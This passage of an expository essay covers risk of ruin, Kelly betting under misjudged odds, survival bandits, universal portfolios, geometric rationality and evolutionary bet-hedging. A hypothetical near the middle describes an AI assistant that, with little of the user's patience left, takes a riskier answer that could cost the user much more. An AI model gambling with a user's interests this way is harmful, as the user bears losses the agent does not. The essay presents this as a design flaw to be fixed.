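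Minimizing the chance of ruin can also require taking more risk. In *Optimal Investment Policies for a Firm With a Random Risk Process* (1995), Sid Browne studied a firm whose cash flow is unpredictable and outside its control. The firm can invest in one risky stock, but no investment policy eliminates the risk of bankruptcy. Suppose the business breaks even on average, with a standard deviation of $1 million a year, and cash earns nothing. The stock returns an average of 6% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, and its returns are independent of the business's cash flow. If the firm never buys the stock, it is certain to go bankrupt eventually.

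If the firm holds a fixed $f million of stock, its yearly gain has a mean of 0.06f and a variance of 1 + 0.04f². In the continuous version of gambler's ruin, the probability of ever losing a reserve of x million dollars is

e^(−2 × mean × x/variance).

The ratio of mean to variance is highest at f = 5. The firm should therefore hold $5 million of stock whether its wealth is $2 million or $100 million, borrowing if necessary. Its probability of ruin is then e^(−0.3x), which is 22% with a reserve of $5 million and 5% with $10 million. A Kelly investor without such a business would instead put 150% of their wealth into this stock, which is $3 million for someone with $2 million and $150 million for someone with $100 million.

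Browne proved that when cash earns no interest, minimizing the probability of ruin gives the same policy as maximizing expected exponential utility of wealth at a fixed future date. In this example, the utility function is −e^(−0.3W), with wealth W in millions of dollars. Unlike the logarithm, it is finite at zero wealth. The equivalence fails when the interest rate is positive, so maximizing exponential utility cannot generally replace minimizing the probability of ruin.

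Dutta compares an agent that wants only to survive with one that maximizes lifetime expected utility and gets some immediate benefit from its choices. The survival agent takes the same action at every level of wealth. If it does not discount the future much, it picks the action with the highest ratio of mean gain to variance, as Browne's firm does. The utility maximizer changes its choices as it gets richer, accepting more variance or a lower mean gain in exchange for more immediate benefit. Both are less likely to fail if they start with more wealth, but the survival agent's risk falls faster unless the two aims coincide completely.

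For some investors, the better aim depends on how much they already have. Browne (2011), in *Survival and Growth with a Liability*, considers someone who must withdraw money at a fixed rate forever. If the withdrawals are $40,000 a year and a safe asset pays 4%, $1 million covers them permanently. An investor with more than that can keep $1 million in the safe asset and invest the rest for growth. An investor with less is in what Browne calls the danger zone. *Maximising Survival, Growth, and Goal Reaching Under Borrowing Constraints* (2012) explains that no investment policy removes the possibility of bankruptcy there, and that the investor aims to make survival as likely as possible.

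## Whether an agent can learn the odds without being ruined

The rules for limiting ruin, like the Kelly formula, assume the probabilities are known. Browne's firm knows the mean and variance of its stock, and the risk-constrained bettor knows the chance of every outcome. Most bettors have only estimates. Some agents can improve their estimates only by taking the risks they want to measure, and they may go broke before they have learned enough.

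### The cost of misjudged odds

Suppose an even-money bet wins 55% of the time, but the bettor believes it wins 60% of the time. The Kelly formula then gives a stake of 20% of wealth instead of 10%, and growth falls from 0.5% per bet to about zero.

Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, explain why. Let the true chance of winning be 0.5 + d, where d is small. A stake of a fraction f then gives a growth rate of about 2fd − f²/2, which is highest at f = 2d. A bettor who misjudges the chance by e stakes 2(d + e) instead, and the growth rate becomes

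2 × (d² − e²).

Growth is zero when the error equals the bettor's true advantage over an even chance. The table shows exact growth rates when the true chance of winning is 55%.

| Believed chance of winning | Kelly stake | Growth per bet at full Kelly | Growth per bet at half Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.38% | 0.22% |
| 55% | 10% | 0.50% | 0.38% |
| 57.5% | 15% | 0.37% | 0.47% |
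| 60% | 20% | −0.01% | 0.50% |
| 65% | 30% | −1.62% | 0.37% |

At full Kelly, estimating the probability of winning five percentage points too low reduces growth as much as estimating it five points too high. But a bettor who guesses too low keeps all their money, while one who guesses too high takes large risks for no growth. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes half Kelly as reserving a fixed fraction of the bank as cash. It gives up some growth when the estimate is right, but does much better when the estimate is too high.

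A bettor who estimates the 55% chance from 100 past results will typically be wrong by about five percentage points in either direction. This bettor's growth rate at full Kelly averages only 0.12% per bet, by Aldous and Bruss's approximation for random errors. In preliminary work, Aldous and Bruss found it difficult to improve on full Kelly by allowing for such errors, but in this example the same approximation gives half Kelly an average of 0.30%. Full Kelly does better than half Kelly once the typical error falls below about three points, which takes roughly 280 past results.

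Investors can offset some estimation errors by buying options. But whether this works better than holding only the stock depends on the option's price and the direction of the error, according to *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025).

The football bets in KellyBench show how a lack of data can make a bet look good. Luton Town had not played in England's top division since 1992, so the language models had no record of it there. In one run, GLM-5 traced its apparent advantage on Luton's matches to this gap and stopped betting on them, but it kept betting on the two other newly promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly judged such an advantage implausible but still followed its statistical model. Grady and colleagues report that runs which adapted fully during the season lost 11% on average, while runs that never adapted lost 70%. Adaptation may not explain the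 whole difference, because the strongest models were also the ones that adapted.

### Learning on a limited budget

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, without knowing their average rewards. It learns about an arm only by choosing it. In a *survival bandit*, rewards can be negative. Each reward is added to the agent's budget, and the agent must stop permanently when the budget runs out.

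Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019) formalized this model in *Open Problem: Risk of Ruin in Multiarmed Bandits*. They asked how to define regret when the goal is both high rewards and a low chance of ruin, whether guarantees for related bandit problems carry over, and what strategy is optimal.

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, give the first theoretical answers. One of their motivating examples is a drug trial, which doctors must stop if the patients do too badly. They assume that an agent can have a positive chance of surviving forever by pulling a single arm every time. If no arm offers that chance, ruin is certain under every policy.

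Even with this assumption, no policy can keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds in every environment, because the first pull alone can raise the probability of ruin. Suppose an agent has 5 units and two arms. Each pull wins or loses one unit, and one arm wins 60% of the time while the other wins 40%. An agent that knows the better arm and always pulls it goes broke with probability 13.2%. An agent that doesn't know must guess. Even if it learns which arm is better right after its first pull, a wrong guess raises the probability of ruin to 15.4%. If it chooses the first arm by coin toss, the probability is 14.3% on average.

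The small difference of 1.1 percentage points adds up because a survivor goes on to earn 0.2 units per round. The first guess therefore lowers average earnings by about 2,200 units over a million rounds and 22,000 over ten million. As with the two doors, the agent cannot use information that arrives after the choice to undo the damage.

No policy is best in every environment, so Riou and colleagues look for a *Pareto-optimal* policy, one that no other policy can beat in one environment without doing worse in another.

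### Dividing the budget among the arms

Their analysis starts with the probability of ruin. If an arm wins one unit with probability a and loses one with a smaller probability b, an agent that starts with B units and always pulls that arm has a chance of going broke of (b/a)^B, by the gambler's ruin formula. Pulls that neither win nor lose delay the outcome but don't change this probability.

Now let the agent give each arm its own share of the budget and stop pulling an arm when that share is gone. The agent goes broke only if every arm uses up its share, so its probability of ruin is the product of the separate probabilities:

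(b₁/a₁)^B₁ × (b₂/a₂)^B₂ × …, with any ratio above 1 counted as 1.

Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can get below this product for one set of arms without exceeding it for another. The order of pulls does not affect the result, as long as the agent keeps to the shares. The table applies the formula to the same two arms and a budget of 10 units.

| Units for the first and second arm | Ruin if the first arm is the better one | Ruin if the second arm is the better one |
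|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 13% | 13% |
| 8 and 2 | 3.9% | 44% |
| 10 and 0 | 1.7% | 100% |

An agent that knows which arm is better faces a 1.7% risk of ruin. An agent that does not know can get close to 1.7% only by accepting a much higher risk if it guesses wrong. If there are ten arms and only one is favourable, dividing the capital equally leaves one unit per arm and a 67% chance of ruin.

An agent that keeps strictly to these shares may survive but permanently abandon an arm with a high average reward, because an unlucky start used up that arm's share. The safest arm may also not be the most profitable, as in Riou and colleagues' simulation with a budget of 9 units.

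| Arm | Chance of winning a unit | Chance of losing a unit | Average reward | Ruin if always pulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 13% |
| Second | 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Third | 40% | 60% | −0.20 | 100% |

An agent that knew these figures would build up a reserve with the second arm and then switch to the first. Riou and colleagues' final policy does something similar without knowing them. It begins with equal shares of 3 units. Among the arms that still have money, it picks the one with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. When its budget first passes a threshold, 810 units in this example, it divides the money among all the arms, including those it had abandoned. It repeats this at 1,620 units, 2,430 units and so on. By then, the agent can lose hundreds of units on a bad arm without being in danger of ruin.

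If the agent knows the number of rounds in advance and sets the threshold accordingly, this policy is Pareto-optimal for rewards of −1, 0 and 1. Riou and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for any rewards between −1 and 1.

Riou and colleagues simulated each policy 200 times over 20,000 rounds. Their final policy went broke in 4.5% of runs, close to the 6.4% that the formula gives for equal shares. A standard optimistic algorithm went broke in 10% of runs and a form of Thompson sampling in 30%. The difference between 4.5% and 10% is only 11 runs, so the comparison with Thompson sampling is more convincing. Other researchers have modified the optimistic algorithm to reduce ruin, but Riou and colleagues cite only experimental support for those versions.

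### Gambling with the last of the budget

An agent that knows the odds may still gamble. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies survival bandits with known probabilities and agents that maximize expected total reward. When its budget is low, the agent plays safe if many rounds remain, to protect its future rewards, but gambles if few remain, because it cannot lose more than it has.

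In their example, an AI assistant answers a user's questions, and the user's patience is its budget. A moderate answer gains 10 units with probability 90% and loses 20 otherwise. An extremely detailed answer gains 10 with probability 95% and loses 100 otherwise. The moderate answer has the higher expected reward, 7 against 4.5. But if only 10 units of patience and one answer remain, the assistant can lose only 10 units with either answer. The expected reward becomes 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so the assistant gives the riskier, detailed answer.

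The user may still lose the full 100. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would change nothing, because the assistant would still lose only its last 10 units. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest instead rewarding a safe alternative, if one exists, such as asking the user for more detail. A survival objective also needs a long enough horizon, even when the agent estimates the odds well.

### Growing almost as fast without knowing the odds

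Investors can do much better than survival bandits. Thomas Cover's *universal portfolio*, published in 1991, uses no probabilities, yet it approaches the long-run growth rate of the best fixed mix of assets, which nobody knows until afterwards. An investor with a fixed mix restores the same proportions after every period, for example 60% in shares and 40% in cash.

A simplified version shows why this is possible. A bettor divides $101 equally among 101 accounts. The first account always stakes 0% of its money, the second 1%, and so on up to 100%. No account can fall below zero, so the total is always at least as large as the best account. The bettor ends with at least 1/101 of what they would have had if they had put all $101 into the best account.

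The factor of 101 applies only once, so it lowers the logarithm of final wealth by at most 4.6 however many bets are made. That is at most 0.46 percentage points of growth per bet over 1,000 bets and 0.046 over 10,000.

Cover's portfolio spreads the money over all possible mixes instead of 101. The single best mix then receives an infinitely small share, but its close neighbours do nearly as well. With two assets and T periods, mixes within about 1/T of the best one keep a substantial part of its final wealth, and they hold about 1/T of the starting money. An exact calculation gives the bound

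final wealth ≥ (final wealth of the best fixed mix)/(T + 1).

With m assets, the divisor is at most (T + 1)^(m − 1). The shortfall in growth per period is therefore at most (m − 1) × log(T + 1)/T, which tends to zero as T grows. The bound holds for every sequence of prices, even one an opponent chooses, but it ignores trading costs.

A coin game shows how long this takes. In each round, the player divides all their money between heads and tails, and the money on the correct side doubles. Putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails has the same effect as betting 20% on heads and keeping the rest in cash. In this game, Cover's method puts a share of (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2) on heads. The table assumes that exactly 60% of the tosses land heads.

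| Tosses | Growth per toss, best fixed mix | Growth per toss, universal portfolio | Universal portfolio's wealth relative to the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.01% | −0.09% | 1/8 |
| 1,000 | 2.01% | 1.69% | 1/26 |
| 10,000 | 2.01% | 1.97% | 1/81 |

After 100 tosses, the learner has lost 9% of their money, while an informed bettor would have multiplied theirs by 7.5. If the coin lands heads on 50 of the 100 tosses, the learner keeps only 12% of their money, while someone who held cash keeps all of it. The universal portfolio guarantees nearly optimal long-run growth, but it does not prevent large losses along the way.

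### Small stakes and whole actions

Both Cover's investor and Riou and colleagues' agent divide their money among options they know little about, but the division harms the agent far more. Half a fortune grows at the same rate as a whole one, so an investor who puts half their money into the wrong option still ends up with at least half of what the right option alone would have earned. In the survival bandit, every pull risks a full unit. An agent that reserves 5 of its 10 units for a bad arm has only 5 to absorb losses on the good one, which raises its chance of ruin from 1.7% to 13%.

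The contrast is sharper for the two doors when their rewards of 1 and 0 are growth rates. An investor who could send half their money through each door would always end with at least half of the best possible wealth, a loss of at most 0.69 log units however long the game lasts. An agent that must choose a single door, and does so by tossing a coin, loses 500 log units on average over 1,000 steps.

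A bettor can also make test bets as small as they like. Someone who stakes 0.1% of their wealth on each of 100 bets still has 90% of it in cash even if every bet loses. By then, they have learned a good deal about the odds.

A bettor who keeps some wealth in cash can recover from a loss, much as a learning agent in a communicating environment can find its way back after a wrong action. A Kelly bettor who has lost half their wealth, for example, can win it back. In both cases, later gains can make up for the mistake.

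Riou and colleagues exclude arms that never lose, because such an arm makes it possible to avoid ruin altogether, even if the agent does not know which arm it is. With rewards of −1, 0 and 1, the agent can always pull the arm with the highest average reward so far and drop any arm whose total falls below zero. It then loses at most one unit on each arm other than the safe one, so an agent with five arms and 5 units cannot go broke. Riou and colleagues also describe Kumar and Kleinberg's algorithm for a related problem with limited resources. Its regret grows only logarithmically, but it relies on an arm that safely replenishes the resources. Riou and colleagues consider such an arm unrealistic for most of their applications, including drug trials.

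The bettor's advantage comes from having both a safe option that earns nothing (cash) and divisible stakes. If stakes are indivisible, an agent with one unit left can avoid ruin by never betting again, but then it earns nothing, however good the other arms are. If it could bet a fifth of a unit, its wealth could start growing again.

The delivery robot can safely take the detour. But if nobody had told it about the 1% risk of an accident in the crowd, it could not learn about that risk by taking the detour, and it could not test the crowd by risking only a small part of itself. Unless it could watch other robots or ask someone who knew, it would have to go through the crowd to find out. Its first accident would come, on average, on the hundredth trip and would destroy it.

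## What plays the part of wealth, and whose average counts

Money is easy to divide, so a bettor can learn from small stakes. It also has a natural zero, and a bettor can reinvest it so that gains compound. The delivery robot's points have none of these advantages. They do not earn further points, and the designer could have scored every trip 1,000 points higher without changing which route is better. A designer who wants the robot to maximize growth must therefore decide what should grow. The designer must also decide whose history to look at, because a company with a thousand robots can replace the ones it loses.

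### Rewards without a natural zero

Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 4 or toss a fair coin for a reward of 1 or 9. The toss has an expected value of 5, but its geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two equally likely rewards, is 3. The table shows what happens if the designer adds 10 to every reward.

| | Certain reward | Coin toss | Expected value of the toss | Geometric mean of the toss |
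|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 4 | 1 or 9 | 5 | 3 |
| After adding 10 | 14 | 11 or 19 | 15 | 14.5 |

The toss's expected value is 1 higher than the certain reward, both before and after the change. The certain reward has the higher geometric mean at first, but the toss does once the designer adds more than 3.5. An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its reward switches to the toss at the same point.

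Over a fixed number of steps, adding a constant to the reward on every step, even those after the agent's destruction, raises every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. (If only intact robots received the constant, it would be a bonus for survival.) Designers who use expected return therefore don't have to choose a zero point for rewards. Many of their rewards are also negative, such as the delivery robot's −1 for each time step, and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

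### Geometric rationality

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has made the boldest attempt to extend Kelly's idea beyond money. In *The Geometric Expectation* (2022), he replaces the sum in an expected value with a product. If the outcomes x₁, x₂, … have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, their geometric expectation is

x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × …

Garrabrant uses the term *geometric rationality* for techniques that tend to maximize this quantity for "natural features" of the world or the self. In Kelly betting, the feature is wealth. For a forecaster scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual result, it is that probability. His third example is Nash bargaining, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains.

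All three have an obvious zero: no money for wealth, a probability of zero for a forecast, and, in bargaining, what each party would get without an agreement. If two people can share $100 and would otherwise get nothing, the product of their gains is largest when each gets $50. If the first person could get $20 without the other's help, the product becomes (x − 20) × (100 − x), where x is the first person's share, and it is largest when x is $60. An agent that chooses alone between arbitrary rewards has no such zero.

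Even with money, it is easy to take the geometric mean of the prizes instead of total wealth. One reader of Garrabrant's essay asked about a coin toss that pays one cent or $100. The geometric mean of the two prizes is $1, which is absurdly low. But for someone who already has $1,000, the geometric mean of final wealth is $1,048.81, so the toss is worth almost $49. Another reader replied that people should maximize their bank balance, not the addition to it, but most rewards don't add to any such balance.

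Others suggested adding a constant to a bounded utility function to make all its values positive, but the best choice then depends on which constant is added. Garrabrant concedes that he has no complete theory and that where the zero points come from is an open question.

Some critics think it makes no sense to average utility geometrically, because in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory utility is by definition the quantity whose ordinary expected value a consistent person maximizes. If a designer asked you to write down how good each outcome would be, so that a robot could act for you, you would first want to know how the robot will average your numbers, and then choose numbers that lead to the behaviour you want.

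Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, uses "utility" for how good an outcome is. Two people can agree on how good every certain outcome is and still choose differently between gambles, and he thinks it would be wrong to say they have different utility functions. This position is coherent, but it makes the zero-point problem more serious. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no meaningful zero, because adding a constant never changes which gamble a person prefers. Harwood needs a scale on which one outcome can be twice as good as another. Many of his examples count lives, which do have a zero, but that does not provide a zero for rewards in general.

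### Resources and options as capital

An agent's resources seem to fit the role of wealth better. A battery or a budget has a clear zero, and running out often ends the agent's work. But not all resources compound. Money can, because twice as much can earn twice as much interest, but the charge in a battery doesn't produce more charge.

Many traps also leave resources intact. The wheeled robot that has rolled down a staircase may still have a full battery and all its parts. If the only charger is on the lower floor, a robot that maximizes the logarithm of its battery charge might roll down on purpose.

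A designer could instead count the places that the robot can still reach. Suppose each floor has 1,000 positions and the robot can go down the stairs but not up. Rolling down reduces the number of reachable positions from 2,000 to 1,000, so the logarithm of that number falls by 0.69. This measure detects the trap but not how bad it is. If the lower floor had a million positions, the logarithm would fall by only 0.001, although the robot would lose just as much of its work upstairs. If all its work were on the lower floor, rolling down would do no harm, but the logarithm would still fall. The measure also cannot distinguish the good door from the bad one, since the agent can reach only one place behind either.

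Weighting each place by the reward available there would solve these problems. The agent's capital would then be the best long-run reward it can still obtain, which falls whenever the agent enters a trap. But ordinary reinforcement learning already estimates this quantity, and taking its logarithm again requires deciding where zero is.

### A fleet that replaces its losses

A single delivery robot with many trips ahead of it should avoid the crowd. The answer can be different for a company that owns 1,000 robots, pools their income and pays C points to replace each one it loses. A trip through the crowd then earns an average of

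0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × C = 89.1 − 0.01C points,

compared with 80 for the detour. The crowd is the better route if C is below 910.

With C = 500, the company loses about 10 robots in each round of trips. After paying for replacements, it earns about 84,100 points a round, with a standard deviation of about 1,900, compared with 80,000 from the detour. Only 37% of the original robots survive 100 trips, but the company earns close to the average income in every round. The ensemble average over robots therefore describes what happens to the company over time.

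If a wrecked robot can be replaced, the loss from an accident is at most the price of a new one, however many deliveries the old one would have made. This price serves as L, the finite penalty for ruin that a designer would otherwise have to choose.

A company with only one robot could also replace it, but might not have the money. If the company starts with no savings, the robot must complete six trips to earn 500 points, and it has a 6% chance of an accident before then. A fleet of 1,000 almost always earns enough in the first round to pay for its losses many times over.

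Pooling can also help when gains compound. Harwood imagines a large society in which everyone plays the coin game that adds 50% or removes 40%. If the winners give half of their gains to the losers, a player who starts with the same wealth as everyone else gains 25% or loses 15%. The growth rate is then about 3% a round, compared with a loss of 5% without sharing. If the players share everything equally, each one gains 5% a round.

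All of this requires accidents and coin tosses to be independent across robots. Suppose the robots share a software fault that has a 1% chance of destroying all of them in any round. The expected income from deliveries is still 89,100 points a round, but the fleet now has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds, the same as a single robot. After the accident, no robots are left to earn the price of new ones, so the fleet is effectively one individual unless the company has already saved the 500,000 points it needs to replace them all.

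### Evolution under shared and separate risks

Evolutionary biologists have studied the same distinction. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) describes a population in which each individual chooses between two actions before it reproduces. The weather is sunny with probability 80% and rainy otherwise. One action produces three offspring in sunshine and none in rain, and the other does the reverse. Offspring inherit their parent's behaviour.

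| Behaviour | Growth factor per generation, separate weather | Growth factor per generation, shared weather |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the sunshine action | 2.40 | Extinct after the first rain |
| Choose it 80% of the time | 2.04 | 1.82 |

If each individual has its own weather, always choosing the sunshine action gives the fastest growth. If they all share the same weather, a type that always does this dies out the first time it rains, and the fastest-growing type chooses the sunshine action 80% of the time. A Kelly bettor who had to split all their money between sunshine and rain at equal odds would also put 80% on sunshine.

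Zhang and colleagues consider the geometric mean more compelling in biology than in finance. Samuelson's objection has little force in biology because a lineage can outgrow its rivals without having any particular taste for risk. This explains which behaviour spreads, but it doesn't establish what an agent ought to want.

Biologists call a strategy *bet-hedging* if it raises the geometric mean of reproductive success across generations but lowers the ordinary mean. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* distinguishes two main types. Conservative bet-hedgers play safe, while diversifying bet-hedgers produce varied offspring, so that one bad year does not affect them all equally. A company could similarly protect a fleet of robots by running different software on different robots.

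*Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) simulated populations of 5,000 individuals over 2,000 seasons. A safe strategy always yielded 1.8, while a risky one yielded 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability. The risky strategy has the higher arithmetic mean, 2, but a geometric mean of 0.87.

When individuals made one choice before reproducing and all faced the same conditions, evolution strongly favoured the safe strategy. When their risks were independent, the risky strategy spread, even though about half of the individuals that used it had hardly any offspring. The risky strategy also won under shared conditions if each individual made ten choices before reproducing and its offspring depended on the total payoff. Good and bad results then partly cancelled out within one lifetime, much as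 they do across a fleet.

However, a high geometric mean does not guarantee a high chance of survival. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated shrinking populations that started with 100 individuals. Some had a growth factor of 0.8 or 0.75 with equal probability, and others had 1.2 or 0.5, also with equal probability. Both pairs have a geometric mean of about 0.775, but more of the populations with larger swings survived 15 generations. A run of good years may be the only way for a declining population to last longer, just as bold play helps a gambler in an unfavourable game.

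In another comparison by Okabe and colleagues, the strategy with the higher geometric mean survived more often for about 30 generations but slightly less often after 40. They still consider the geometric mean a useful guide. They also note that a population's chance of survival improves significantly if its members disperse and experience different conditions.

### Small parts of a large whole

Garrabrant considers an argument that even someone with logarithmic utility should often maximize ordinary expected value. Suppose a donor has $100,000 to give to a cause that already has $1 billion. Before giving, the donor can stake the whole $100,000 on a fair coin toss that either triples it or loses it, for an expected gain of $50,000. A Kelly bettor with no other money would never stake everything. But if the donor wants to maximize the expected logarithm of the cause's total funds, the risk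 reduces the value of the toss by only about $11, because the logarithm is almost a straight line over such a small range.

This reasoning fails if many donors take the same risk. If 10,000 donors with $100,000 each provide all of the cause's money and bet it all on the same coin toss, the cause has a 50% chance of losing everything. Garrabrant thinks the argument fails when donors' decisions are highly correlated, but he accepts that it is stronger when outcomes are mostly independent.

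The size of the whole can also affect choices in strange ways. Harwood imagines a starship captain with a million passengers, half of them in danger. One plan would certainly save 40,000 of those in danger. The other has a 10% chance of saving all 500,000 and otherwise saves none. A second fleet, many light years away, may or may not still have its own million people.

| | Certain plan | Risky plan |
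|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors in the captain's fleet | 540,000 | 550,000 |
| Geometric mean of all survivors, second fleet lost | 540,000 | 536,000 |
| Geometric mean of all survivors, second fleet intact | 1,540,000 | 1,544,000 |

The risky plan has the higher expected number of survivors whatever has happened to the second fleet. A captain who maximizes the geometric mean chooses the risky plan only if the second fleet is intact, though neither plan can affect that fleet. Harwood admits that this seems absurd but offers a partial defence. A conservationist might reasonably take more risks with a colony of rare parrots after learning that another large colony exists. Similarly, humanity might become more cautious if it learned that it was alone in the universe.

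### Humanity has no second copy

Some people use ergodicity to argue that expected value is a poor guide to humanity's survival. Harwood considers a lottery with a 51% chance of doubling all the goodness in the universe, now and in the future, and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each play raises expected goodness by 2%, so someone who maximizes it would accept every time. After ten plays, expected goodness would be 22% higher, but there would be only a 0.1% chance that any goodness remained. Harwood points out that humanity cannot share its gains and losses with many other earths.

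This is a good reason not to treat humanity like the delivery fleet. Nobody can buy a replacement for humanity, so extinction has no price like C. But that doesn't mean humanity should maximize a growth rate. Someone who considers twice as much goodness twice as valuable and accepts the lottery once has made no mistake about time, just like Samuelson's square-root bettor. Most people would refuse the lottery, but a suitable utility function can represent that preference too. When benefits do not compound, expected value already gives survival great weight, as it does for the delivery robot.

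The geometric mean can also be too cautious. Harwood compares a certain loss of 99.9% of the population, which would reduce eight billion people to eight million, with a gamble that carries a 10^−100,000 chance of extinction and otherwise makes the population as large as anyone likes. The geometric mean favours the certain loss. Like the expected logarithm, it also cannot rank policies that all carry some risk of extinction. Harwood avoids this problem by replacing extinction with a tiny population and letting it shrink towards zero. This leads to the rule that puts survival first and growth second.

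Even if there is only one humanity, its members' interests can conflict with its survival. Suppose the last 1,000 people alive must choose between a plan that has a 60% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one, and a plan that is certain to save 500 of them, chosen at random. Each person is more likely to survive under the first plan, so people who cared only about their own lives would all vote for it. But the geometric mean of the number of survivors is zero under the first plan and 500 under the second. Harwood considers a similar conflict an important criticism of geometric averaging when the people in danger are a small part of humanity, but he thinks the method's extreme aversion to zero makes sense when they are all of humanity.
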